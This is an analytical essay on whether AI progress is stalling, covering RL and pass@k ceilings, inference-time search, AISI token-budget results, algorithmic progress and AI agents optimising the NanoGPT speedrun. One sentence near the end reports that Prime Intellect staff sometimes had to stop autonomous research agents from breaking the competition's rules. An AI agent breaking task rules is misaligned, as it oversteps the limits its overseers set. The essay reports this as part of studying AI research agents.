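An invented example with two problems shows how a base model can even overtake the trained one. The base model solves each problem in 1% of its attempts. RL raises the first problem to 50% but favours an approach that rarely works on the second, which falls to 0.05%. The average chance of solving a problem is then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
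|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 128 | 72% | 53% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 70% |

Most users would much prefer the model after RL, since they want a correct answer the first time. But RL has made the model less likely to ever solve the second problem.

In mathematics, a model can pass this test by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked mathematical solutions by hand and also used programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and is much harder to guess.

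The way RL works gives some reason to expect this result. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain a success only about 1.6% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. At one in a million, it will practically never get a useful signal from that problem. This limit can move, though, because what a model learns on easier problems can raise its success rate on harder ones until they provide a signal too.

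ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, suggests that longer reinforcement learning can lead a model to solution strategies beyond those of its base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The trained model found such strategies and rivalled larger models on some tests. ProRL used several techniques to keep the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer and to keep training stable.

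The two results are compatible if RL usually starts by making existing solutions more likely and finds new ones only with longer training and suitable problems. ProRL's small model may also have had more left to learn than a frontier model would. Khatri and colleagues trained for about 3.5 times as many steps as ProRL, but they measured average pass rates, so their curves can't show whether the model gained new solutions or used old ones more often.

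For long tasks, the distinction matters less. Suppose a programming task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the whole task about once in 28,500 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99.5% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. It may have learned no new kind of step, yet it can now do a task that was out of reach in practice. In its 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI says that RL made many of METR's tasks possible and that earlier models could not have done them with any amount of computation at answer time, but it doesn't report a pass@k experiment to support this.

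OpenAI's early reasoning models suggest the same about larger runs. If o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's base model, their much higher scores on the capabilities index mean that RL and longer reasoning could still improve that model a lot after pretraining. The gain from o1 to o3 was less than half the gain from GPT-4o to o1, although OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. That could be a sign of an approaching ceiling, but two gains aren't enough to establish one.

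There is also evidence that a better base model raises what RL can achieve. OpenAI's 2026 breakthroughs in mathematics came with a lower base loss, but its effect can't be separated from that of better RL training. Khatri and colleagues varied the recipe less when they compared Scout with the 8-billion-parameter model. Scout's ceiling was ten points higher, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

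The base model therefore seems to affect the ceiling but doesn't fully determine it, since longer answers, larger batches and a rounding fix all moved the ceiling of the same 8-billion-parameter model. To find a limit set by the base model, a developer would have to keep that model fixed, improve the training problems and recipe until further changes stopped helping, and then check pass@k at large k. Neither OpenAI nor xAI reported such a test when they announced o1, o3 and Grok 4.

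## Searching for answers with more compute

Developers can also use more compute each time a model answers a question, by having it reason for longer or make many independent attempts. Or the model can search a tree of partial solutions. It writes several possible first steps, a scoring program ranks them, and the model continues only from the best ones.

Whatever the method, the model has to produce a correct answer, and then someone or something has to pick it out from the wrong ones, which is called selection. Coverage, the pass@k measure from the debate over RL, counts only whether a correct answer was produced, but a user who receives a single answer needs both coverage and selection.

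### How coverage grows with attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a problem in each independent attempt, its probability of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 11.1%, ten attempts give a 69% chance of at least one correct solution.

Real tests mix problems of very different difficulty, which changes the shape of the curve. Take an invented test with five equal groups of problems, which the model solves in 50%, 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0% of attempts. The average is again 11.1%:

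| Attempts per problem | Coverage if all problems are equally hard | Coverage with five levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 69.2% | 29.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 67.7% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 79.9% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 80.0% |

On the mixed test, each tenfold increase up to 1,000 attempts adds 18 to 20 points, because it lets the model solve roughly one more group. Coverage then stops rising at 80%, since the model never solves the last group. Most of this curve would look like a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic axis for attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such lines are usually the middle of an S-curve, and that o1's published graph is hard to tell apart from one produced by brute-force sampling.

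Search has stalled if making ten times as many attempts no longer raises coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, while solvable problems remain unsolved. For practical purposes, it has also stalled if coverage keeps rising but the share of problems for which a correct answer is selected falls further behind with every tenfold increase in attempts. Search has not stalled if coverage rises in a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis, although each equal gain then takes ten times as many attempts as the one before.

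### Finding the right answer among many

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the share of problems a model solves at least once in up to 10,000 attempts. They allowed up to 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

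Coverage stalled in one case. The Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training text contained too little code. The architecture wasn't the obstacle, because Gemma-2B, a small Google model, is also a transformer, and its coverage of the same problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1% with more attempts.

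A developer can use the extra coverage on software issues because tests check each solution. For mathematics problems without such a checker, Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, by scores from a second network, and by a vote weighted by those scores. With one small Llama 3 model, coverage on a set of mathematics problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the gap between coverage and selection grew from 42 points to 57.

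Lucky guesses don't explain most of that gap, at least on easier problems. The team read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to school-level problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, so a better checker would have had sound solutions to pick out.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting fails because it can return only the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of attempts grows, so a single attempt would be a better choice than a vote over many.

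An imperfect automatic checker also limits the benefit of making more attempts. If it accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, and 1% of the model's attempts are correct, only about 17% of the accepted solutions will be correct. More attempts don't change that share. With the same checker, a model that gets 20% of its attempts right would raise the share to 83%. Real checkers also reject some correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

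Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) reviews research in which combining several weak checkers recovered part of the lost coverage. The gap still appears in *ScaleDiag* (2026), which tests how well four models locate items on a computer screen. Eight attempts raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 points, but choosing the most central position changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. This selection method is crude, so the result is weak evidence of what a better checker could achieve.

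Agents have changed this search more, because an agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again does some of the selection within a single long attempt.

### Budget curves for current models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with different token budgets. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave six models the same tools and between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual limits. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs the researchers told them whether each one was correct. The team also reanalysed two sets of cybersecurity results.

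Scores kept rising well beyond the usual compute budgets on TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions). The FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems. On software tasks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

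On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps little when a model gets weak or no feedback and can't check its own work. But HealthBench was also one of the two tests where splitting the budget among separate attempts worked best, so other kinds of search may still help after one long attempt stops improving.

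The model in those runs was told whether its answer was correct, so it didn't have to choose among its answers itself. The curves are therefore closer to coverage than to the results a user would get. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. It is less artificial in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often see whether an attack worked.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models kept improving as they were given more tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per run. On simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100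 million tokens, with no plateau.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, varied the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
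|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The highest effort was also the cheapest, so these results don't form a budget curve. A model that thinks harder about each move probably wastes fewer moves. On the Standard harness, the gains shrink towards the top, where the score is 62.7%. That harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The same model scored almost 100% with the Provider Adapter, so any ceiling on the Standard harness came from the harness. The Provider Adapter scores are flat only because they can't go much higher.

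### The Erdős problems

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes the problem of selection because a computer can check any proof written in it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test five models on 68 conjectures from the collected problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

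They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different versions of the agent software. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together solved five problems and cost over $220,000, while the fixed-budget run solved two for roughly $20,000. These two results don't show how the number of solutions grows with spending, because the number of attempts, the budget for each attempt and the agent software all changed at once. Nobody can tell whether Astra solved problem 571 because it had another try, because it could spend $617 on it, or because the software was different. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that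 the extra attempts are not a benchmark score and leaves a systematic test to future work.

A pricing mistake produced something closer to a controlled comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the team metered its spending at about half the real rate. The unsuccessful attempts in the fixed-budget run actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved problem 1 in that run for $405, which didn't count because it exceeded the $300 limit. With the same software and one attempt per problem, Astra therefore solved two problems within $300 and three within about $550. One additional solution is too little to estimate a trend, and Astra had paced its work according to the wrong budget.

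The failures don't establish a stall either. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, about three per conjecture, and settled none. If its average chance of success on them were 1.7% per attempt, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 172 would fail. At that rate, 100 attempts on a single conjecture would have about an 82% chance of settling it. But Astra might equally never solve most of them.

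By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. AI could therefore solve several problems on which Astra had failed, but these outside results can't extend Astra's curve.

### Ord's claim about recent gains

If search keeps paying, progress may depend on spending more on every answer. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, puts numbers on his claim that reasoning models improved mostly by giving longer answers. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far its probable base model fell below the line. That distance is what RL added at equal length, and he credits the rest of the improvement to longer answers:

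| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The direction of this result is convincing, but the percentages overstate how cleanly the gains can be divided. RL taught the model to use long reasoning, so the older model couldn't have gained 28 points just by writing more. The evidence also comes from a single pair of models, and Ord leaves comparing successive reasoning models to further work. This evidence can't show where the gains of 2026 came from, when OpenAI's base models were also improving quickly.

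*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objects that AI bills can rise either because models do longer tasks or because they spend more on the same task. If a model does a one-hour task for $10 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $80, the cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. Spending $80 on the one-hour task, by contrast, would bring AI closer to the cost of a person. Redwood thinks most progress in 2025 didn't require a higher cost per hour of human work, but its graphs use made-up data to illustrate the idea.

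AISI's data suggest that both causes contribute. The fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, as Redwood would expect. But when AISI raised the token limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose only sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. Models don't always use the full limit, so their actual token use may have grown less than 20-fold.

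The cost of a given result also falls over time. Epoch AI found that an OpenAI model from April 2025 needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell less sharply, to about a third. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though it suspects that benchmarks overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind part of this trend.

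### Search with a stronger model

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. On AISI's simulated corporate network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. These models differ in RL as well as pretraining, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better base models.

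Brown and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of model size by comparing models from the same family. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the models' coverage curves had about the same slope, but the stronger models' curves were shifted toward fewer attempts. A stronger model therefore needs fewer attempts by a constant factor to reach the same coverage, much as most improvements to the transformer save a constant share of training compute.

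*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) predicts a growing advantage instead. In its simplified mathematical model, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−β), and better training raises the exponent β until the difficulty of the problems sets a limit. If training raised β from 0.2 to 0.4 (invented values), ten times as many attempts would remove 60% of the remaining failures instead of 37%. Levi advises investing in training until the exponent stops rising, and in more attempts after that. The model is linear and assumes a perfect checker, so it is unclear how well this applies to large language models.

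A weaker model can sometimes search more efficiently than a stronger one. With equal compute, Brown and colleagues got higher coverage on mathematics problems from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 70 billion, because the smaller model could make more attempts. On the competitive programming problems, the larger model was almost always better.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, finds that models trained with more compute score higher for any given amount of compute per answer. To match them, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute per answer. Unlike in AISI's cybersecurity curves, performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every release period the paper examined.

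Suppose a developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and the model would need 10 million tokens to answer a hard question. With 100 billion active parameters, each answer would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Training with a tenth of the compute would save 9 × 10^25 FLOP but add about 5 × 10^19 FLOP to every such question. After roughly 1.9 million of these questions, the developer would have used more compute overall than with the larger training run.

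## The search for better architectures and training recipes

Developers can also improve a model without using more compute, by changing the network's design, the optimizer, the training text or the settings. If larger runs of today's transformers stopped producing worthwhile gains, progress in pretraining would depend on such changes. A slowdown in finding them would be a second warning sign.

### Shifting the curve or steepening it

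Researchers usually measure these improvements by the compute multiplier described earlier, also called the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute because it can differ between small and large runs.

Suppose an old recipe follows a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, and a new recipe matches its loss at 10^22 FLOP with a quarter of the compute. The gain at that size is 4, but there are at least two ways it could continue:

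| Compute with the old recipe | Compute needed if the curve shifts | Gain | Compute needed if the curve steepens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4 | 10^23 | 10 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 | 4 × 10^24 | 25 |

If the curve shifts, the exponent stays at 0.15 and the new recipe saves three quarters of the compute at every size. For the same compute, it lowers the loss above the floor by about 19%. If the curve steepens as in the table, the exponent rises to about 0.19 and the saving grows with size.

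Shifting a scaling curve doesn't change the limit it approaches. If the transformer architecture imposed such a limit, a better optimizer could help developers reach it with less compute but not get past it. A steady supply of such improvements helps developers, but it can't rule out a limit.

### How much of past progress came from the transformer

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, analysed 230 published models, 103 of them transformers. Gundlach and colleagues give its overall estimate as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. The rate didn't clearly fall after the transformer appeared in 2017.

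Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that total with experiments. The changes they tested on small models explained less than a factor of 10. They could explain much more only by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, where the total came to about 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 |
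| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 |

These gains multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. The factor of 352 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from curves measured on tiny models, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might be worth only a factor of 20.

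*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, about 7x, or 20% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study as giving 60x, close to their own estimate of 77x at 2017 compute levels. Most of the difference between 77x and 352x comes from scale, since the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

This makes a stall easy to miss. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because larger runs benefit more from the old switch to transformers. But it would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress by that measure would be zero. Finding out whether researchers are still discovering useful changes requires comparing each new recipe with a recent one.

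Multiplying the gains from published improvements can also exaggerate progress. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, they measured a 7.9-fold gain over their LSTM, but multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain. Some of the changes apparently fix the same problem.

More recent estimates use test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how much less compute later models needed for the same ability. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them. They may be higher because this measure, like the index, also picks up gains from RL and longer reasoning.

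### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate improvements in training text from improvements in the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open model recipe and a public text collection released that year. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and collections, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run.

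The model recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and covered changes to the network, the optimizer and the training settings. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered with more sophisticated methods, such as a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

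Patel and Han trained these models on different collections of text, so they couldn't compare them by their loss on one fixed text. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the data improvements were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the model improvements to using 3.7 times as much.

The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, together they amount to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

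The 12-fold gain probably comes more from better text than from more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough to train on without repeating any text.

The obvious weakness is scale, since these runs used about one two-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less in larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget would have to train on the same text many times.

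Model improvements may matter more at scale than the factor of 3.7 suggests. Patel and Han point out that many of them made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into the available memory. If the 2019 recipe fails at the compute used in a modern run, a multiplier can't meaningfully describe the newer recipe's advantage at that scale.

Other evidence also suggests a smaller gain from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. However, the researchers who made the comparison claimed a factor of ten for their own new dataset.

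A member of Gundlach's team argues in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* that how developers used their data mattered more than its quality. Andrej Karpathy, who made the NanoGPT training code, matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, with about a tenth of the training tokens. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy used fresh text. The team member guesses that better text alone would be worth a factor of 2 to 4 for the same amount of data.

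HellaSwag scores may also make the newer text look better than it is if that text resembles the test. Patel and Han's result has the same problem, because text that prepares a model well for multiple-choice questions won't necessarily help as much with programming or long documents.

The supply of text is finite, so if better data rather than better models drove most of the progress, pretraining could slow once developers have filtered the web as well as they can. Patel and Han raise this possibility but say they have no active reason to expect it. Much depends on model-generated text, which they didn't test.

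### Small models that overtake large ones

Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel, argues that size and compute have become poor guides to a model's performance, because small recent models often beat much larger older ones. If a developer can gain more from a better recipe than from a bigger network, relying mainly on scale looks wasteful.

Newer small models can overtake older large ones even if the scaling law holds perfectly. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2019 with 10^23 FLOP. If Patel and Han's combined 44-fold gain in compute efficiency applied at that size, a developer in 2025 could match that model with about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. At the same ratio of text to parameters, the new model would be nearly seven times smaller. Using the new recipe with the full 10^23 FLOP would still produce a better model than either.

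Chinchilla, which beat the larger Gopher, is an earlier example. Both models used the same amount of training compute, so comparing only their parameter counts would suggest that Chinchilla needed less compute than it did.

Showing that scaling has failed would require comparing runs of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Marin's Delphi runs meet that condition, and their results were close to the forecasts.

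Hooker's argument is stronger as a warning about how long a compute advantage lasts. If recipes improve by a factor of 1.9 a year, they make up for a tenfold lead in compute in about three and a half years. At a factor of 2.8, they take a little over two years. Someone who only needs today's level of performance may do better to wait than to pay for a huge run now.

Improvements in recipes depend partly on compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, developers with large budgets got most of the benefit of the past decade's ideas, while small runs progressed much more slowly. If a company stopped scaling and relied on better recipes, its recipes could improve more slowly too.

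### The NanoGPT records

Estimates covering many years can't reveal a recent slowdown, so a public series of results on a fixed task is useful. The NanoGPT speedrun is a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) took this target from Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

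Contestants can change almost anything except the text and the way it is split into tokens. They also have to repeat their runs often enough to show that the loss is unlikely to be due to luck.

| Date | Best time (minutes) | Speed relative to the first run |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | 1 |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | 1.8 |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.03 | 8.9 |
| February 2025 | 3.00 | 15 |
| July 2025 | about 3 | about 15 |
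| About October 2025 | 2.33 | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 31 |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | 33 |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | 35 |

The last speedrun time comes from a post by Wang (2026) about an AI system's result. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the flat stretch in the first half of 2025. Contestants cut the time by more than half within the next year, even though they had already applied so many improvements that it would have been reasonable to think they had found nearly all of them.

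The early pace was unlikely to last. METR (2026) used an AI model to help sort 77 records by where their ideas came from. The first 20 mostly applied or adapted published techniques, while a third of the later ones introduced something new. Over the whole period, applying published techniques made training 6.7 times as fast, adapting them made it 3.0 times as fast, and new ideas made it 1.6 times as fast.

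The period since February 2025 is therefore a better guide to the rate of discovery. Training became 2.3 times as fast in about 16 months, or roughly 1.9 times as fast each year. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* averages the competition's gains over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6 times a year. By either comparison, the recent record shows no stall.

Most of the speedup comes from doing less computation rather than running the same computation faster. By early 2025, contestants had cut the training text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, nearly as large a reduction as in training time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that everything other than reduced computation sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1, though this relies on AI models' estimates of the compute used in each run.

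Individual improvements have become small and hard to find. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students tried a couple of dozen changes, including new optimizers, activation functions and learning-rate schedules. Most made things worse. Several of the optimizers relied on slow averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but the run lasted only about that long.

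In the change that worked, the students let each part of the attention mechanism learn how much duplicate information to remove. The duplication arises because a token's attention output includes some information about the token itself, which the network already carries forward separately. The change added 36 adjustable numbers and cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410, which saved 0.6 seconds.

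djdumpling calls the existing recipe "a tight local optimum along nearly every direction we probed". That doesn't mean the search is over, since the successful change opened a direction nobody had tuned yet. But any replacement for an existing component has to beat months of careful tuning, so a better design can easily lose at first.

### Do the improvements survive in larger models?

A technique that saves time on a model with 124 million parameters may not help a model a thousand times larger, and Jordan concedes that some of the competition's methods probably won't scale. He tested an October 2024 version of the recipe at 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2's HellaSwag performance for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, that month's recipes were about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's, so much of the gain seems to have carried over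 to the larger model, though the two tests measured different things.

The clearest success is Muon, an optimizer that contestants introduced in October 2024. An ordinary optimizer can change a matrix of parameters strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon adjusts each update so that the steps in all directions are about the same size. In the competition, training with Muon needed about a third less text to reach the same performance, and the optimizer added less than 2% to the running time. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open models, later adopted it.

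Muon's adoption shows that it works in large models, but not whether its advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the difference between two older optimizers, Adam and SGD, stayed roughly constant with scale. The gains in the competition were also about the same for small and medium models, though slightly larger for the small ones. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds no speedrun technique that clearly becomes more valuable with scale.

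The recent improvements that outsiders can check mostly shift the curve. OpenAI hasn't named the changes behind its 2026 fall in loss, so some of them may have done more than shift it. The competition also can't test for a loss floor, because every contestant stops training once its loss reaches 3.28.

A separate track of the competition tests optimizers more directly. Contestants keep the model and text fixed, change only the optimizer and related settings, and count the training steps needed to reach the target loss. By May 2026, they had cut this to 2,990 steps. By August, there was a new claim of 2,600, 13% fewer. But fewer steps don't always mean less compute, because this track has no time limit and a complicated optimizer can make each step slower.

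### AI agents that tune training code

AI systems now take part in this search. METR mentions that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, sped up the low-level programs that run on GPUs. METR also found four NanoGPT records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. None involved a particularly deep idea, but most recent human records didn't either. One of the agents found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

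The agents have since become more successful. A system built by the company Recursive set the June 2026 record, cutting the previous time by 3%. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* also reports a 1.3-fold speedup on NanoChat, another small training task.

Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude can speed up training code about 52-fold. Such a figure depends heavily on the starting point. For example, Recursive's NanoGPT code is 35 times as fast as Karpathy's original but only 1.03 times as fast as the record it replaced.

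Faster code also does not speed up research by the same factor. If a team spent half its time running experiments and the other half choosing them and interpreting the results, making the experiments 52 times as fast would not quite double the team's pace.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the speedrun's optimizer track for about two weeks. They carried out around 10,000 runs, and the Claude agent reached 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human result at the time.

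The agents did this by combining and tuning known methods, many of which people had recently posted online. In one phase, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and the agents did not improve on the baseline. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

In August, Prime Intellect ran a larger test without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best agent, based on Claude Fable 5, reduced that to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the 2,600 steps claimed for a human-made recipe.

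Most models found similar ideas, but the strongest ones ran better experiments. They reran experiments with borderline results, removed components that no longer helped, and retested rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Weaker models often dropped an idea after a single run, or attributed a crash to the idea when their own bug had caused it.

None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. They may also have learned some successful techniques from their training text, a problem METR raises with all such comparisons. Still, careful testing of known ideas could be very valuable. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error.

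Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the lack of new ideas was due to the models or to the task. The optimizer track doesn't allow changes to the architecture, so no agent could have found a successor to the transformer there.
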